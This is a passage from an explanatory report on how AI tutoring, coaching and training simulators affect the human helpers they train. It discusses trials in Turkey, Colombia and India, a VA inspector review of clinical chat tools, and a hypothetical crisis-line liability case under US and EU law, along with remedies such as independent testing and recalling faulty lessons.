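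Pupils whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated and rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average exam results did not change significantly, but Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that among pupils of lower-performing teachers, exam results fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. That fall in exam results would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

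These effects are small, but they are effects on the pupils themselves. An outside body ran the exams, so generous or strict marking by the teachers can't explain the difference. Many pupils scored near the top, which makes differences harder to detect. The researchers also didn't measure motivation at the start, so they couldn't adjust for any existing difference.

The comparison group could use other AI tools. In an interview with Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, republished by FutureEd as *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu said the trial may therefore understate the risks of relying heavily on AI. This is right if all such tools do similar harm, but the trial is weaker evidence about other tools if the fault lay in this particular assistant.

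On average, teachers did not change their minds about whether AI helps pupils learn, so a school that relied on their opinion would have missed the fall in motivation. Sungu and colleagues see a conflict of interest, which economists call a principal-agent problem, because the teacher saves time while the pupil gets a duller lesson.

### Did teachers stop doing the work?

Sungu suspects that teachers used the assistant as a substitute for their own effort. The best evidence is how they used it. About two-thirds of their conversations with it were for producing materials such as homework and exams, and only 16% were for help with differentiation, misconceptions or feedback. The typical conversation contained two requests, which suggests that teachers accepted what it produced.

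But the software's records don't show what teachers did with the material afterwards. A teacher could have copied out a worksheet after two requests and then spent an hour rewriting it. EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* reports on interviews with 57 teachers in Australia and Sweden, many of whom described constantly checking, reworking and sometimes rejecting what AI produced. These teachers were describing their own diligence, and in other countries, so the interviews don't refute Sungu, but they do show that short conversations are weak evidence of carelessness.

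Sungu also thinks that AI-written materials lose the teacher's "personal voice", which could bore pupils even when the teacher has checked every line. Trust and Maloy, in *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, found that civics lessons planned by chatbots were no more engaging than existing ones. This is consistent with Sungu's view, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lessons were worse. Sungu and colleagues did not watch any lessons or analyse the materials, so both explanations remain guesses. Comparing the worksheets pupils received with what the assistant had written would have done much to settle the matter.

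Substitution alone also can't explain who lost out. If all teachers had swapped their own worksheets for the assistant's, the best teachers' pupils should have suffered most, because those teachers' worksheets were the best. Sungu suggests that stronger teachers treat the AI's work as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. This is plausible and resembles what happened with the radiologists, where the least experienced followed the AI most closely.

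Even if Sungu is right, the trial doesn't show that teachers lost skill. Nobody tested how well they taught once the assistant was gone.

### Why weaker helpers gained in one trial and lost in the other

Pupils of lower-rated tutors seemed to gain most from Tutor CoPilot, the live-suggestion tool for maths tutors, whereas in Turkey the pupils whose exam results fell were those of the weaker teachers. The two trials differed in many ways.

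| | Tutor CoPilot | Turkish assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI wrote | A reply to one pupil's mistake | Notes, homework and exams, mostly for whole classes |
| What it had to go on | That pupil's recent messages | The curriculum and whatever the teacher typed |
| What it often replaced | "Good try", or giving away the answer | The teacher's own preparation |
| When the helper could see whether it worked | In the pupil's next message | Perhaps not until the homework or a test |
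| Who counted as a weaker helper | A tutor with low ratings | A teacher whose pupils had lower marks than colleagues' pupils |
| How researchers measured learning | A quiz at the end of the lesson | A final exam |

Part of the reversal may not be real. The extra gain for lower-rated tutors could be due to chance. Tutor CoPilot also had no detectable effect on the end-of-year test, which is more like the Turkish exam than a quiz is. A safer conclusion is that Tutor CoPilot probably didn't harm pupils of weaker tutors, while the Turkish assistant probably did harm pupils of weaker teachers.

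A bigger problem is that the "lower-performing teachers" in the Turkish study may include good teachers with struggling pupils, because teachers kept the same classes and the researchers judged them by those classes' earlier marks. If so, the lesson might be that generic materials harm struggling pupils, who most need a teacher to adapt the work to them, whoever teaches them. Tutor CoPilot's platform, by contrast, gave pupils whichever tutor was free, so weak tutors did not usually have weaker pupils.

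If the reversal is real, the most convincing explanation is that the two AI tools left different amounts of work to the helper. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot still had to run the conversation, and found out within a minute if a suggestion had confused the pupil. The suggestions also followed a method that the researchers had developed with experienced teachers, so weak tutors benefited from some of those teachers' judgement. The Turkish assistant could produce a finished worksheet even if the teacher had not worked out what the class found difficult, and weak teachers may have been more likely than strong ones to skip that step.

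A trial in Colombia suggests that lesson planning with AI is not harmful in itself. In *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026), maths teachers in low-income public schools in Bogotá received a planning tool designed to recommend ways of teaching pupils at different levels in the same class, and training in how to use it. After about three months, their pupils' maths scores were roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in comparison schools. This preliminary figure covers only 29 of the 158 schools. The researchers did not select those 29 at random, and some schools had not kept to their assigned groups. The teachers also had 20 years' experience on average, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, so they may resemble the stronger Turkish teachers more than the weaker ones.

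### Finding a coach's wrong advice

An AI coach can serve good teachers worst. Hill and colleagues describe an informal test in which Hill asked ChatGPT 5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, to assess transcripts of a weak, a middling and an excellent maths lesson. Its assessment of the weak lesson was close to that of experts. For the middling lesson, it suggested telling pupils to convert a percentage by moving the decimal point two places, whereas the experts wanted an explanation of why the two forms are equal. It disagreed most with the experts about the excellent lesson. It marked the teacher down for accepting several correct answers to the same question, and recommended "concise, step-by-step directions" that would have left pupils with less to think about.

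Three lessons are too few to show how often this happens. But the mistakes all push teachers towards drilling procedures, and a teacher who followed such advice every week could get worse while believing they were improving. In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 71% of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for feedback or coaching, according to Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026).

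*How to train your robot* (Thomsen, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong when Room to Read, an international literacy charity, built its own AI coach for teachers of beginning readers. Teachers fill in a form about a lesson or upload a video, and the app gives advice in Hindi or English. Thomsen, who directs instruction for the charity's literacy programme, did not want advice from the open internet, so the team gave the app nearly 1,000 pages of the charity's own manuals and lesson guides. Staff then tested the app by hand and asked the developers to fix each bad answer they found.

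This testing missed several problems that emerged when the charity piloted the app in 20 schools in the Indian state of Jharkhand from August 2025 to April 2026. Teachers reported that the app identified what they had left out but did not explain what to do instead. It marked partly completed activities as "not done", and some of its advice, such as holding a parent-teacher meeting, had nothing to do with the lesson.

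The team traced much of the trouble to the size of the library. The app retrieves only a few passages that seem relevant before answering. Because the manuals covered the same topics many times in slightly different words, near-copies of one passage could crowd out the useful one. The team cut the library to under 200 pages, with a single description of each teaching practice, why it matters and how to do it. They also wrote general rules for every answer instead of correcting answers one at a time.

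Thomsen now runs every item on the observation form through the app, using hundreds of tests instead of dozens, and scores each answer for accuracy, teaching quality, relevance and fit with the classroom. The scores let Thomsen compare versions of the app and see which items still produce weak advice. Only Thomsen has scored answers this way so far, and teachers have not yet tried the corrected app in their classrooms.

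Both checks can miss errors. Teachers complained about useless or absurd advice, but they would have had less reason to complain about a plausible tip like moving the decimal point. Thomsen's scoring could catch that kind of mistake if the charity's own method, which is the standard for the scores, is sound. The team also used AI to condense the manuals, so an error at that stage could now appear in the one description the app relies on, with no second passage to contradict it.

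A second reader, preferably an experienced teacher from outside the charity, would help with both problems. The teachers in Jharkhand who have already acted on the old advice won't learn of any of these corrections unless somebody tells them.

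## Who is answerable when a helper was taught wrongly

Room to Read at least knew which 20 schools had tried its faulty coach. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could not tell which patient records its clinicians had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them for errors. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found this gap in the use of two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. These tools assist clinicians and were not built to train them, but an organisation that can't trace AI errors in written records will find it even harder to trace them in what its staff have learned.

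### What the VA's inspectors found

Clinicians paste patient information into these tools and add an instruction, such as to draft a note. The inspectors examined 135 instructions that staff had shared. Seventy-nine were clinical, mostly for writing notes (56) or summarising a patient's care (17). VA did not vet the shared instructions or test what the tools produced from them, and it could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools. The review cites research on AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

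VA already had stricter rules for a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA classes it as "high-impact", which requires testing before use, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. VA did not put the chat tools in that class, although staff were using them for much the same work. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes something new instead of linking to existing pages.

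VA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The search could have missed errors caused by AI, because the system had no category for AI and a clinician who found a mistake in a colleague's note could not see whether AI had written it. VA's patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision.

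The review describes a risk but does not report harm to any patient. It recommends that VA define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, consider applying the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to its safety monitoring. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two outright, with April 2027 as the target for all three. Its plan includes testing the tools, but also penalties for staff who use them inappropriately.

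The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to sort through interviews and documents, then checked its output against the originals. A helper whose training ended months ago can't do the same, because they have no original to compare with what the AI coach taught them.

### One missed question

An invented case shows how the law might treat a training tool. Maya volunteers for a charity's crisis line in the United States. In March she practises on a simulator that a vendor has built on another company's language model. The simulated callers never open up when she asks directly about suicide, and she earns no credit for asking. The charity's manual tells volunteers to ask, but Maya gets high scores without asking. In October, a caller tells her that his family would be better off without him. She comforts him but doesn't ask whether he is thinking of suicide. He thanks her, hangs up and kills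 himself that night.

His family could try to sue Maya, the charity, the vendor or the model's developer. No court appears to have ruled on harm to a recipient that came from an AI training tool, so the likely answers have to come from cases about human teachers, books and other software. To win a negligence claim, the family must generally prove that the defendant owed the caller a duty of care, breached that duty and caused his death by doing so. The details vary by state.

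**Maya.** American law does not generally require people to help strangers, but anyone who chooses to help must do so with reasonable care. However, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court decided that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.

If Maya owed a duty, the manual would help show that a careful volunteer would have asked. It would be much harder to prove that asking would have saved the caller. Many courts also treat suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant had a special duty to prevent it, as a psychiatric hospital has towards its patients.

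Maya probably would not have to pay damages in any case. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects a charity's volunteers from claims over ordinary carelessness, but not over gross negligence or recklessness. Her training would help her, because doing what the simulator rewarded would be hard to call reckless. The Act does not cover paid responders. Courts judge licensed professionals by what a competent professional would have done, so bad teaching is usually no defence for them.

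**The charity.** The Volunteer Protection Act does not protect the charity. Organisations are often liable for the carelessness of people who work under their direction, including volunteers, although some states limit claims against charities. The family could also argue that the charity itself was careless in training and supervising Maya. They would need to show that it knew, or should have known, that the training was inadequate. That claim would depend partly on whether anyone had tested the simulator or reviewed Maya's calls. If reviewers had already seen several new volunteers fail to ask, the claim would be much stronger.

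The charity would have much to argue about because seven months passed between the lesson and the call. In that time Maya talked to many callers and colleagues, any of whom could have influenced her. If she asked about suicide in some of those calls, it is hard to attribute her failure to ask in October to the simulator. She may not remember where the habit came from, and the vendor may since have replaced the version she used.

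A government service might have a further defence. Courts have often ruled that people cannot sue the federal government over how an agency chooses to train its staff, because they regard that choice as a policy decision. This defence could apply to the Veterans Crisis Line, which uses ReflexAI's simulations and is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

**The vendor.** American courts have been reluctant to hold teachers liable for what their students later do. In *Moore v. Vanderloo* (1986), Iowa's Supreme Court rejected a patient's claim against the college that had trained her chiropractor, who had treated her neck before she had a stroke. Courts call such claims educational malpractice and usually refuse to hear them, partly because they do not want to decide how a subject should be taught and partly because so much besides teaching affects what a student does. In *Dallas Airmotive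 v. FlightSafety International* (2008), a Missouri appeals court also rejected a claim that a company known for its flight simulators had trained a pilot badly.

Product liability might let the family get around these cases, since it can make a company pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. A court would first have to decide that the simulator is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide lost their case against its publisher because the court did not regard the ideas in a book as a product. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots rely on them as technical instruments. A simulator conveys ideas, as a book does, but helpers may also rely on it as a technical instrument.

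The most helpful recent decision for the family is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a boy who killed himself after using a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Maya's simulator treats a direct question about suicide like any other remark, which sounds like a design fault. But unlike the boy, who had used the chatbot himself, Maya's caller never used the simulator.

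European law will soon be more favourable to the family. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would still have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but a court could order the vendor to disclose evidence. The court could also presume the defect or the causal link if the family showed that it was likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. Maya's mistake would not reduce what the vendor owed the family.

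The directive does not treat information as a product, though. In a 2021 case under the older rules, a reader was hurt after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. A vendor could argue that its simulator likewise only passed on bad advice, while the family would reply that the software malfunctioned. No court has settled which description is right.

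The model developer has the most distant connection to the call. It supplied a general language model, which is more like a component than a finished simulator. In the United States, the maker of a component is usually liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product. The new European directive also covers components, but only defective ones.

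The family would therefore have to show that the fault was in the model and not in the vendor's instructions. In the first CARE experiment, the suspected fault was in the instructions. A different fault, such as a model's tendency to play clients who calm down too easily, might be the developer's responsibility. But the developer could reply that it never offered the model for training crisis volunteers, and that the vendor should have tested it for that purpose. If the developer had updated the model after the vendor's tests, the two companies might each blame the other.

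### A fault that no single case can prove

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose that volunteers with ordinary training fail to ask about suicide in 10% of the calls where they should, and volunteers who used the faulty simulator fail in 30%. If the simulator never prevented a failure, the chance that it caused any particular one is:

(0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67%

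Suppose also that asking would have had a 60% chance of saving this caller. A claim against the charity for the way Maya handled the call could then succeed, since 60% is more than half. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that the simulator's fault led to the death is 0.67 × 0.60, or about 40%, so the claim against the vendor would fail. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often one question would prevent a death.

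A smaller fault would be even harder to prove. If a simulator raised the failure rate from 20% to 24%, the chance that it caused a particular failure would be 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%. It would cause about 1,700 extra failures across 42,000 calls, but no caller's family could show that it probably caused the failure in their case.

Real lawsuits involve testimony and documents as well as rates, so a family with a clear record of what the simulator taught might do better than it would on rates alone. But lawsuits will probably still miss many faults worth fixing, which is a good reason for rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

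### Which tools Europe's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes such rules on "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. High-risk uses under the Act include evaluating what people have learned in education and vocational training, and monitoring and evaluating workers.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would bring in an AI that evaluates students if its evaluation counts towards a grade or qualification, and leave out one that only helps them to improve. Applied to the kinds of tools in earlier sections, the draft suggests the following:

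| Tool | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Simulator that gives university students feedback only | Not high-risk |
| The same simulator, if its scores count towards a grade | High-risk under education |
| AI coach for schoolteachers | Outside education, but possibly high-risk under employment |
| Software that monitors and scores paid responders' calls | Probably high-risk under employment |
| The same software for unpaid volunteers | Unclear |

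Volunteers may not be covered, because EU case law defines a worker as someone who works under another's direction in return for pay. In the Commission's draft, "employment" also includes self-employed people and others without a formal contract, but the reasons given concern livelihoods and careers. The rules might therefore not cover software that graded Maya's calls, though they would if the charity paid her.

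Whether a tool is high-risk can also depend on how a teacher uses its output. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. It is high-risk because teachers use the reports when deciding final grades, even though it also gives students feedback to learn from.

The Commission's draft guidelines may be narrower than the Act. The Act, as quoted by Limante (2026), covers evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A simulator that chooses the next exercise based on a trainee's last score arguably uses outcomes in this way, but the draft leaves such adaptive systems out. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, so they could still adopt the wider reading.

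Distinguishing grades from feedback makes sense for protecting students, whose careers may depend on a grade, but it does little to protect recipients. A bad lesson is just as dangerous to a caller whether or not it was graded, and feedback that trainees trust may shape their habits more than a final grade does.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in education and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Simulator vendors are likely to replace the underlying language model often, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

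The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Organisations that use AI once had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. A crisis line could probably comply by giving volunteers a short course on AI, without checking whether they could recognise a bad lesson.

### Therapy laws and training tools

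American states have begun to restrict AI in mental health care, but mainly its use with clients. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids using AI to conduct therapy or make independent therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may use AI for supporting tasks such as keeping records if they take full responsibility for it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

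The Act does not mention training tools. A therapist practising with a simulated patient is not treating anyone, so they could learn from a faulty one without breaking the law. The Act probably covers AI feedback on recordings of real sessions, though. If a therapist uses AI for support and the session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first be told in writing that AI will be used and why, and must consent.

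The Act allows licensed professionals to use AI only for tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and it forbids them to let AI detect emotions. Both rules seem to exclude live suggestions from a tool like the one in Singapore, which drafted supportive replies and tracked the client's mood. But the Act exempts peer support, so a peer supporter in Illinois could use such a tool even though a licensed psychologist could not. Helpers with less training would have more freedom to rely on the AI, and the Act would give their clients no right to know about it.

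Maya's position is less clear. The Act defines peer supporters as people with lived experience of mental illness or recovery from substance use, which not every crisis volunteer has. But if answering crisis calls counted as therapy, unlicensed volunteers could not do it at all, which the legislature probably did not intend.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Whatever the law decides, people may blame Maya because hers is the only voice on the recording. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology.

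One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. They received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

A helper trained by an AI may be even easier to blame. Plane crash investigators at least know there was an autopilot. The simulator wasn't in use during Maya's call, so a reviewer would hear an ordinary mistake by a volunteer and might never ask how she learned to make it.

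The VA review shows how an organisation can create a crumple zone without meaning to. VA leaders gave clinicians tools that nobody had tested for clinical work, then emphasised the clinicians' own responsibility for using them. A clinician who checks one note against one patient's record can't discover that a popular instruction produces the same mistake in a hundred other notes.

Laws often assume that a human overseer will catch an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute point out that European rules rely on such oversight without defining what makes it adequate or what skills it requires. In their experiments, a warning made people copy a biased AI less but did not stop them, so it isn't fair to blame helpers for everything that follows just because they were told to be careful.

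There is still a good case for holding the professional responsible. A patient needs one person who has to answer for their care, so that they aren't sent from one software company to another. The professional is also the only one who sees the patient, and may notice something no designer could have foreseen. If several parties share responsibility, each may assume another is checking. Professionals have always learned from imperfect teachers and textbooks, and few people would excuse a surgeon for using a dangerous technique because a lecturer had recommended it.

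This argument is strongest for experienced professionals, who can judge the AI's advice against other knowledge. It is weak for someone like Maya, whose idea of a good call came largely from the simulator. Having the manual is a reason not to excuse her completely, but the scores gave her repeated evidence that she was doing well.

The charity should be the first to answer to the family. It chose the simulator, could have tested it and could have reviewed Maya's calls, while she could do none of these things. The charity could then try to recover some of the money from the vendor. This would give the vendor a reason to fix the fault, and the family would not have to prove what went wrong inside the software. But many software contracts limit what the vendor must pay, and a small charity may not be able to negotiate better terms. Crisis lines buying together would have a better chance.

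### Testing the simulator first

Independent testing is the most useful remedy because it can find a fault before any helper learns from it. For Maya's simulator, a tester could write two trainee scripts that are identical except that one asks directly about suicide. The tester would run each script a hundred times, because a language model's replies vary, and compare how often the caller opens up and what score the trainee gets. If the results are the same, the simulator does not reward asking. A similar test with empathetic and unempathetic replies could have checked CARE's patients for the suspected fault before any trainee met them.

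Somebody other than the vendor should choose the scripts, ideally experienced responders and people who have called such lines. They should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the instructions. Testing will miss faults that nobody thinks to look for, and a simulator that passes may still teach something wrong over many sessions. An organisation therefore also needs a way to deal with faults it discovers later.

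### Recalling a lesson

When a lesson is wrong, the organisation has to find everyone who learned it and teach them the corrected version.

That requires a log of what each helper was taught, including the date, the versions of the model and instructions, the conversation, and any scores or feedback. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but the minimum period is generally six months. Maya trained seven months before the call, so the record of her training could already be gone. Organisations should keep these logs for at least as long as a helper is likely to work for them. They should also limit who can see the conversations, because trainees may stop taking risks in practice sessions if they fear that mistakes will count against them.

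With a good log, a crisis line could handle the fault in Maya's simulator as follows:

1. Identify everyone who trained on the affected versions, including those who have since moved to another service.
2. Tell them exactly what the simulator got wrong. "The AI may have made mistakes" is too vague for someone who believes they learned good practice.
3. Have them practise asking about suicide with a person or a corrected simulator, and give them feedback.
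4. Review some of their real calls over the following weeks, and retrain those who still do not ask.

The last step is essential because none of the trials in earlier sections tested whether retraining removes a habit that an AI coach has taught. Retraining might quickly fix something as definite as a missing question. A vaguer habit, such as expressing sympathy in the AI's stock phrases, would be harder to describe and probably harder to change. Retraining also takes experienced staff away from callers, so a service should save it for faults that could do real harm and correct minor ones with a message.

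Incident reports can reveal faults that testing missed. VA's plan to add an AI category to its reporting system should help with the chat tools, because their users know that they used AI. It would help less with training, because a supervisor who reports Maya's call has no reason to tick a box for AI. A better form would record how and when the helper trained, whatever the type of incident. An analyst could then notice that volunteers who used one version of a simulator were failing to ask the same question. Calls like Maya's may still go unreported because they seem to end well.

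Recipients would get the least protection from being told in advance that their helper trained with AI. A suicidal caller can't evaluate a simulator, and an announcement at the start of the call could put them off talking. A crisis line could instead publish on its website which training tools it uses and who has tested them, so that journalists, researchers and other services can ask questions on callers' behalf.

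After serious harm, disclosure matters much more. The caller's family does not know that a simulator existed, so they can't ask for its logs or find out whether it misled other volunteers. If the charity discovers that Maya's training contributed to her mistake, it should tell the family, even though this may help them sue.
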